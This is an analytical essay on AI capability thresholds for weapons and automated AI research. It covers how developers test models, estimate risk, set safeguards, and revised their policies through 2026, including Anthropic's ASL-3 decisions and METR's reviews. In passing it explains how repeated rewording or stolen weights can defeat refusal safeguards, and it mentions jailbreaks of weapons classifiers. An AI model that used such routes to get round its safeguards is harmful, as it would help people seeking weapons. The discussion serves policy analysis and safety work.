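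Karnofsky also suggests an experiment that involves no AI. Novices in one group can message a human expert, who plays the part of a future model, and novices in the other group cannot. The experiment shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, though it reveals nothing about any particular model. Researchers can turn the conversations into automated tests, for instance by showing a model a photograph of a novice's failed attempt and asking what went wrong. The experiment also tests the threat model. If novices with access to an expert did no better than novices without it, there would be little reason to fear a chatbot that was only as good as the expert.

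In the cheapest tests, which were also the most common in 2024, a model answers questions about chemistry and biology. The questions are deliberately easier than advising on a real weapon, so a model that can't answer them is unlikely to be a useful adviser. But a good score doesn't show that a model would be useful, since many people who could pass a biology exam would be useless in a laboratory. As models improve, they pass these tests, which then stop being informative.

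For that stage Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that someone could in principle run within about a year. In one example, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still not increase the danger outside the laboratory, but the developer would have no better test left to run, and Karnofsky thinks it should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability.

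Any of these tests can underestimate a model if evaluators have not found the right instructions, given it extra training or connected it to the right tools, and an attacker might do better. The tests can also overestimate a model that has memorised similar problems from its training data. Karnofsky expects that nobody will ever be able to completely rule out a tripwire capability in a model. So developers sometimes take precautions against capabilities they cannot rule out, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it applied biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

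### The margin and the safeguard

Because tests are imperfect and models improve between them, the developer needs to act before the capability is clearly present. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", which warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Suppose the dangerous level is a 10 percent success rate among novices, and the rate doubles every six months. A developer that tests every six months should set the alert at 5 percent. If the rate starts doubling every three months, the developer has to either lower the alert to 2.5 percent or test every three months, and the framework allows for both options.

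A wide margin means expensive safeguards for models that may not need them. Google therefore lets its staff raise the alert level if they judge that a model is still far from the danger level and its risks are acceptable. This is sensible if the first setting was too cautious, but it also lets the company avoid acting on an inconvenient alert.

The safeguard has to work against someone who keeps trying. If a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and each rewording counts as an independent attempt, a user who tries ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Karnofsky therefore sets the standard that even a determined user should reliably fail, and wants a dedicated team to attack the safeguards and approve them only if it cannot get past them.

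Refusals also fail if an attacker obtains the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because he can then undo the training that makes it refuse. The developer therefore has to protect the weights from theft, and how strong that protection must be depends partly on the actor in the threat model. For its threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google recommends security somewhat above the second of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. It does so partly because it thinks the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be highly capable thieves. If the threat model had started with a foreign intelligence service, the same capability would have called for much stronger security.

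### Putting numbers on the risk

A developer that has found a dangerous capability still doesn't know how much harm to expect from it. A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

added harm per year = number of actors × chance that each attempts an attack in a year × rise in the chance of success × damage per success

Anterola and colleagues' formula for cyberattacks has the same structure but starts from the number of attempts. The version above splits that number into the number of people who might attack and the chance that each one does. It assumes that the model makes attackers more successful but doesn't lead more people to attack. If easy access to advice also encouraged new attempts, the result would be too low.

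The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people could attempt an attack and might want to, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. That averages one attempt a decade. The model raises the chance of success from 1 percent to 11 percent, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people.

1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.10 × 10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

The figure is a long-run average. It corresponds to one additional successful attack every hundred years, with no added deaths in the other ninety-nine.

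The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other three as they were.

| Uncertain input | Low value | Expected deaths a year | High value | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 300 | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Chance of an attempt in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 1 point | 10 | 30 points | 300 |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 1 | 1 million | 10,000 |

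Experiments with novices can reduce uncertainty about only one of these inputs, the rise in the chance of success. Analysts have to estimate how often people would attempt an attack using a handful of historical cases, in which the would-be attackers had no AI to help them. Damage depends on the weapon, the place and how quickly doctors recognise what has happened. A company could therefore test its model flawlessly and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of a hundred.

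Uncertainty can also raise the estimate. Suppose the analyst thinks the chance of an attempt is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The corresponding results are 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths a year, which average 370. An analyst who used only the middle value would get 100. When one input could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest value contributes most of the expected harm, so uncertainty is a poor reason to treat the risk as small. The average of 370 is uncertain too, because it depends on three values the analyst chose.

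### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A rule meant to limit harm could be written in terms of harm. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold, because it directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a member of the public's annual risk of death from each plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, and somebody has to judge separately how much harm would follow.

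Risk thresholds have some advantages. A regulator can use the same unit for cyberattacks and for weapons, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller danger. A company that has to say in advance how much risk it will accept cannot see a worrying estimate and then decide that it is tolerable. But the company can still produce a conveniently low estimate, and the last table shows how easily it could do so without lying.

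Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend combining a limit on risk with a capability threshold. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses a model of the routes to harm to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit. The company bases its decisions mostly on this capability threshold, which is easier to test.

With the invented numbers above, suppose a government will accept no more than 50 expected deaths a year from a model. The allowable rise in a novice's chance of success is then:

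50 ÷ (1,000 × 0.0001 × 10,000) = 0.05

The capability threshold is a rise of 5 percentage points, from 1 percent to 6 percent. It would be 50 points if attempts were ten times rarer than the government assumed, and half a point if they were ten times more common. No evaluator can measure how common attempts are, yet the threshold varies by a factor of a hundred across that range, which is a good reason to let such estimates inform a threshold but not determine it.

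Koessler and colleagues (2024) thought that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict, since attackers might never get access to the model or society might improve its defences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same criticism. It describes capability as a proxy for risk that mainly captures the possibility of harm and often neglects outside factors such as who the attackers are. Developers then find it harder to justify their safeguards or decide how strong they should be. The method is also poorly suited to risks that don't show up in performance tests, such as damage to fundamental rights.

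The criticism is correct but incomplete. Capability affects the formula mainly by raising the chance of success, so a fixed threshold will allow twice the risk if the number of attackers doubles. But a rule based directly on risk needs all four inputs, and for weapons three of them are close to guesses. A developer can test capability before release and act on the result. Older regimes also commonly use proxies. A bank's capital ratio is a proxy for the chance that the bank will fail, and regulators have kept it despite its poor record in 2008. Regulators can use past bank failures to judge how poor that proxy is, but nobody has a comparable set of failures for AI-assisted weapons.

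Ziosi and colleagues raise a further problem with the baseline against which a company measures added risk. Suppose five companies release models in turn, each raising a novice's chance of success by 2 points over the best model already available. If each company compares its model only with its rivals' and applies a 5-point threshold, none reaches it, even though the novice's chance has risen by 10 points in total. A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes harder to use every year, because evaluators have to find or imagine people who work without tools that everyone now has.

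### What three companies have written

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, known kinds of weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons. In the threat model, the main obstacle to developing these is now a scarcity of specialists, so the threshold covers an AI model that could take their place.

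The footnotes to the higher threshold add detail to the threat model. The weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The actor is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. The expertise belongs to a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two similar levels, called High and Critical. OpenAI was preparing to replace the framework in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. But OpenAI still used it to rate Astra on September 1, in *Path to Astra*. Google has one critical level for these weapons and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm.

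| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model helps them do | Make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons of known kinds | Create known biological or chemical threats | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, in reference scenarios |
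| Baseline | Best AI models of 2023 (stated for the higher threshold) | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Other level | Replace scarce specialists in developing new weapons | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention | Material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |

Google's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording describes the help a model gives. All three use words like "severe", "meaningful" or "significantly" rather than a number like the 10 percent chance of success Karnofsky suggested, so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the capability threshold.

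All three baselines are fixed, which guards against the problem of the five companies. But Google still considers rivals' models later, when its staff decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They may take into account that another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. In that case, releasing Google's model probably adds little risk, but every other company could reason in the same way.

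Developers differ more in their responses than in their thresholds. A model at OpenAI's High level needs stronger security, as well as safeguards against misuse before outside release. At the Critical level for weapons, OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google recommends a level of security but says it might wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose specific safeguards, because it cannot always foresee what will be appropriate. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections for known weapons. It also recommends that every leading developer present a strong argument that its models will not make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely, but it does not commit to following all its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

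The previous section limited premise 3 to thresholds that name their safeguards in advance and that outsiders can check. The companies meet these conditions only in part. When OpenAI wrote its framework, it had not specified which safeguards would be adequate at its Critical level, although an order to stop is at least a definite response. On outside checks, Karnofsky noted in December 2024 that companies had given little explanation of how they chose their tripwires, and that no in-depth public report had yet set out the threat modelling behind the ones he discussed. He defended the companies, arguing that waiting for thorough research could take years. Anthropic now promises reports that explain how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, with some passages removed for security. These should help, but a threat model for a weapon is hard to publish in full, because a precise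 account of the obstacles novices face would help them overcome those obstacles.

OpenAI's framework offers unusually direct support for premise 2, that the link between an AI threshold and harm comes from events that have not occurred. A capability gets thresholds of this kind only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
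- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to stop it.

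The "net new" criterion excludes any outcome that people could already have produced in that form without advanced AI. When OpenAI first applies it, there can be few if any past cases to learn from, because a long record of the same outcome would be a reason to leave the capability off the list. These thresholds are designed to anticipate harms, and OpenAI adds in a footnote that safeguards may be necessary against "harms that have never been realized".

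Some capability thresholds are more anticipatory than others. OpenAI describes High capabilities as ones that make existing kinds of threat worse, and Critical capabilities as ones that bring a new kind with no ready precedent. Doctors can say a good deal about what a known disease or poison does to people, so the main uncertainty is whether a novice with a chatbot could produce and use it. For a weapon that nobody has designed yet, the damage is also uncertain.

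### Is a capability an observed condition?

A serious objection to the whole contrast between AI thresholds and the older triggers is that both respond to a present condition. A model that passes a test already has the ability it displayed, and the evaluator reads its score much as a reactor operator reads a temperature. A hot reactor core is not a harm in itself either, and the operator has to infer that it could lead to a release of radiation. If drawing such an inference makes a trigger anticipatory, this is as true of reactor triggers as of AI triggers, and otherwise neither kind is anticipatory.

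The objection is right about the indicator being measured, but the difference is in the evidence that links it to harm. Engineers have heated reactor fuel until its cladding failed, accidents at several plants have shown what a damaged core can release, and doctors have studied people exposed to radiation. An operator who sees a core temperature of 1,200 °F can rely on evidence for each stage that might follow.

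For a model that has passed a weapons test, the evidence covers fewer of the steps that lead to harm. A trial with harmless tasks can show that novices do better in the laboratory with the model's help. For an attack to succeed, someone must also want to carry it out, get the materials, complete every dangerous stage, avoid the police and release a weapon that works. People have attempted such attacks, but no past case shows how a capable AI adviser changes the outcome. Experts therefore have much more room to disagree about a test score than reactor engineers have about a temperature reading. As the earlier table showed, two experts can accept the same score and differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the danger.

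The objection still changes how the contrast should be described, because only the harmful use of the capability is hypothetical. It would be misleading to say that capability thresholds restrict companies because of something imaginary. The difference from a reactor is also one of degree, since researchers can test some parts of the link to harm without waiting for a disaster. In Karnofsky's experiment with human experts, for example, a clear failure would undermine the threat model before any AI model had reached the threshold.

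In one respect, though, AI tests provide weaker evidence than the objection implies. Evaluators seldom observe the capability of concern. They infer whether the model could guide a real attack from its answers to questions or its performance on a harmless task. In August 2026 OpenAI acted on the conclusion that it "cannot rule out" a critical cyber capability, which reflected the limits of its evidence as much as the model's abilities. Reactor operators can also misread a situation, but they can look for a second sign of a leak within minutes. An AI trigger often depends on two uncertain inferences, from the test to the capability and from the capability to the harm.

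Premise 2 should therefore read: *AI capability thresholds are triggered by evidence about an existing model, but at least one essential step from the capability to severe harm rests on a threat model instead of past cases.* This is narrower than saying that such thresholds concern hypothetical dangers. It can also be true of only some thresholds in a company's framework, so a critic or regulator would have to check each one.

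## What happened when AI capability thresholds were put to use

Anthropic has twice acted on its own capability thresholds in a way that outsiders can follow in some detail. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and in November 2026 it declared that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its staff had no clear measurement to rely on in either case. Between the two decisions, the company rewrote what a threshold requires it to do.

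### The weapons safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI safety levels, or ASLs. On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with the third level, ASL-3, which it had never used before. ASL-3 tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers, which are programs that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help novices with such weapons. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer make a good case that Opus 4 lacked this ability, though it had not concluded that the model had it.

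One of Anthropic's tests shows how unclear the evidence was. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude Opus 4 that would not refuse. According to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests, the internet group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63 percent, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would mean significant extra risk, so the result was on the acceptable side. But each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or as high as 6 if the two averages were at opposite ends of their ranges.

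A rule about the burden of proof settled the matter. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of a fixed list of tests, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Doubt therefore counted as a reason to act, whereas in the benzene case the Supreme Court had put the burden of proof on the regulator.

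Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, thinks the threshold did prompt preparation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says the company's models resist jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) on weapons questions better than they would have without such a policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to. People across the company then had to fit the classifiers into the production systems, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partners that host the models to run the classifiers too. Karnofsky's work on the policy may incline him to favor it, but he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

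He is less happy about security. The company concentrated on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow down anyone copying the weights, and he worries that it neglected many smaller and duller improvements. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed that it had to stop even a sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, but Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard on May 14, eight days before it released Opus 4. It argued that this threat model involved large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak would be more likely to allow than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was narrowing a safety requirement about a week before it applied, which a reactor operator cannot do.

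The classifiers also did not cover conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not deliberately exempted contractors, though they may be unlikely to be terrorists. It failed to notice the gap for eleven months, and the public learned of it only when the company disclosed it in August 2026.

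### The grey zone

When Karnofsky helped to develop these policies in 2023, he imagined that a model would cross a single threshold, and that the company would either have its safeguards ready or announce that the danger was real and press governments to act. He now thinks this was a mistake. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, though the results of a well-funded randomised trial were still to come. He calls this situation the "grey zone", where a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot convince most people that it is high.

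Karnofsky does not name the trial. A published example of the same kind is a large trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The group randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With AI models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
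|---|---|---|
| Completed the workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

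The first row offers only weak reassurance because it represents four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. In the previous section's invented example, the government's capability threshold was a rise of 5 points. That government could not have determined whether the models had crossed it from this trial, even with 153 people and several weeks of laboratory time. The trial also provides little evidence about later models, and developers had released several by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

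The grey zone is wide because the other inputs to the risk are so uncertain. In the same example, uncertainty about how often people attempt an attack is enough by itself to prevent an analyst from showing whether the risk is above or below the limit. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to choose whether a company must act as soon as it cannot show that the risk is low, as Anthropic did, or only once the risk is plainly high. Acting at the earlier point imposes burdens that many people consider unnecessary, while waiting for the later one could mean acting years too late. The gap between those two points is much narrower for a bank regulator with hundreds of past failures to study.

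### The policy that Anthropic rewrote

The old policy would have required much more at the next level, ASL-4. The requirements for that level were vague, but Karnofsky says people generally took them to mean protecting the weights against state-backed thieves. In February 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years it would reach capabilities that called for this protection. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar.

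Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 and removed that requirement. For each capability threshold, it lists the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and those it recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. At the automated research threshold, for instance, the company plans ambitious security projects and recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

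Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this had not yet happened.

Karnofsky adds a reason that matters more for trigger regimes in general. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he thinks it would have done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capability or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. Governments put similar pressure on WHO over phase 6 in 2009, but WHO, unlike the company, was not assessing something it owned.

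The new policy replaces the implied pause with softer commitments. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, and it publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. If it decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because competitors would anyway, it has to explain that reasoning. The report must then be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can argue convincingly that the risk is contained.

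Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise, and *Time* reported that it had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Karnofsky replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

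The critics have the stronger case about what the words meant. In its October 2024 changelog, Anthropic described "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The original idea, which the Californian non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) developed with Karnofsky, did include an escape clause, which METR set out in 2023. But a company invoking that clause was supposed to say openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic never did so, because it changed the policy first. By Karnofsky's account, it had not trained anything the old rule forbade, so it withdrew the promise without having broken it. It did this when its leaders thought the promise might soon become burdensome, which is when a rule fixed in advance is supposed to be useful.

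It is too early to say whether the softer version works. Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. That fits Karnofsky's view that people work harder towards an ambitious target they can reach than towards an impossible one. But Anthropic chose the goal itself and was also the one to judge whether it had been met.

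### A threshold for the speed of research

The automated research threshold concerns AI that does the work of AI researchers. The fear is that better models would speed up research, which would produce better models sooner, until the other dangers arrived faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automation.

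The second case has its own conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is higher of the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
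- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its methods become three times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply its effective computing power by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), which a developer progressing at double the rate would achieve in one year.

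The factor of 81 implies a much larger change in the pace of research than "double" suggests. If computing power still grows only threefold, methods have to become 27 times as efficient in a year. That is three years' worth of such improvement, since 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the reasoning a step further. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour:

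rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple the rate of discovery with the same computing power, researchers would need to get nine times as much done. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times at the start, and thinks about ten may be needed now because the easier discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, and her estimate depends on a very simple model of how research works. People's impressions of their own productivity are also poor evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower.

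Anthropic wrote in its changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The company revised the test on April 2, 2026 and again on July 8. The July revision addressed the case in which AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. Suppose a company's models improved by 10 points on some scale last year and by 10 again this year, but would have improved by only 5 this year without AI's help. AI has doubled this year's progress, but progress is no faster than last year. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration.

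Whether the threshold has been met also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year until 2025, rose to 15 for reasons unrelated to AI, and has now reached 25. That is 2.5 times as fast as the original rate, but only 1.7 times as fast as the rate of 15. The threshold has not been met if the rate of 15 lasted for three generations of models, but it may have been met if that rate lasted for fewer, even though today's models are the same in both cases. This question arises at Anthropic, whose August 2026 report attributed the speed-up in 2025 mainly to factors other than AI.

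### From "less than 2" to "met"

That August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered the company's models as of July 15. Automated research had become harder to assess because the best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to distinguish between them (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR (2026) had already criticised the February report's section on automated research for not adequately supporting its conclusion, and had asked for more leading indicators.

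In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. But in the confidential version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that it was still "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

After reading the confidential version of the report, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on November 5, 2026. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Using the confidential report's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".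 Still, most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2 percent, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. It mattered only because the policy attached consequences to the number 2. A bank with capital of 7.9 percent is also in much the same condition as one with 8.1 percent, but an accountant can reliably measure that difference.

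On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was moving. Its researchers had spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data and interviewing staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that the researchers estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. The likely range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so the study's figures are consistent with progress well short of double or far beyond it.

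Cotra concluded from the study and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company itself was by then in the middle of selling shares to the public for the first time, and it settled the matter in the paperwork. It had filed the original prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares that document with two later amendments:

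| Filed | On the threshold | On noticing an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | No current model designated as exceeding it | The company might not notice until afterwards |
| November 2 | The company "may imminently meet" it | The company had in the past not noticed until afterwards |
| November 10 | The company has met it | The same admission |

In the second amendment, Anthropic said it based this finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the amendment concerned the direction of the whole research programme.

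Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. American law makes a company liable to investors for seriously misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a reason to be candid apart from its safety policy. Karnofsky would instead credit the policy's milder consequences. Under the old policy, the same finding might have forced the company to stop training models. In November 2026 it carried no such penalty, and the company made it within nine months of rewriting the policy. This is some evidence for his view that companies assess themselves more honestly when the consequences are milder. But his critics had feared this outcome, in which a threshold for one of the gravest risks in the policy was met and the company did not have to stop anything.

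### Why the rule came to rest on a forecast

According to the filing, much of the company's evidence about its own acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators". Researchers find improvements, train a model that uses them, and test it, and a change in the trend becomes visible only after several such models. Bank regulators had the same problem with lagging capital ratios in 2008.

An invented example illustrates the delay. A company's models normally gain 10 points a year on a capability index, then the pace doubles to 20. Individual results are noisy, so analysts wait until a model is 6 points above the old trend before they accept that the pace has changed. The gap grows by 10 points a year, so this takes about seven months. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in more than fourteen months at the old pace. If each gain speeds up the next, a delay of the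 same length allows even more progress.

Better measurements would help, but METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the relevant capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Public models also show only part of the trend. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic had an internal model more powerful than its best public one and no plan to release it. Mowshowitz reports that recent internal models raise one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

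Letting the company act on what it expects is a sensible response to the delay, and Bangladesh's flood aid works the same way. But flood forecasters can check their methods against old river records, and nobody has a similar record of past accelerations in AI research to check forecasts of the next one.

Premise 2, as last stated in the previous section, is that evidence about an existing model triggers AI capability thresholds. The November 10 finding rests partly on models that did not exist yet, so the premise should include the word "usually". This threshold is more anticipatory than the others because both the capability and the harm that might follow from it are now partly forecast.

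### What outsiders could check

METR had unusually good access for an outside group. It takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed material from its reports and whether its findings depended on that material.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a real concern, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would help others do it. Zinner notes that the missing items included forecasts for future models, and five days later Anthropic based its finding on forecasts. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how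 much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

Readers therefore know that METR broadly confirms the acceleration, but they can't reproduce the reasoning. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, so even a reader who trusts METR is left with a wide range of possible conclusions. Bank supervision also relies on confidential inspections, but banks have to publish their capital ratios. Bank examiners can also demand documents by law, whereas METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it.

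The form of the finding may also affect which duties follow. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold. The company's promises to delay development also concern such models. If Anthropic declared the threshold met only because of what it expects of future models, it can argue that no existing model is highly capable yet. The first promise to delay also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop", but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic said on November 10 that it was still evaluating the implications of its finding. It still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on December 2, so by then it had not changed the threshold after declaring it met.

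### Thresholds that would already have fired

Someone who wrote capability thresholds in 2020 would probably have chosen abilities that seemed alarming then, such as holding a conversation that people mistake for a human's, passing professional exams, or doing part of the research behind the next model. AI models can now do all of these, and no catastrophe has followed. If those thresholds had required developers to stop, the argument goes, the world would have given up years of useful technology to avoid dangers that never appeared. So people should not expect today's thresholds to be any better placed.

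In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, treated a model's early ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. Thirteen months later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not require those safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

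The argument is a good one against attaching drastic responses to early guesses, but it is weaker against having thresholds at all, because the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 delayed the release of a model by nine months, and a threshold that only requires more testing is less disruptive than that. The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about thresholds for abilities that models have only just acquired. Any thresholds people wrote in 2020 would have been guesses about what a dangerous model looks like, whereas a threat model for weapons at least identifies the step at which novices fail, which researchers can test.

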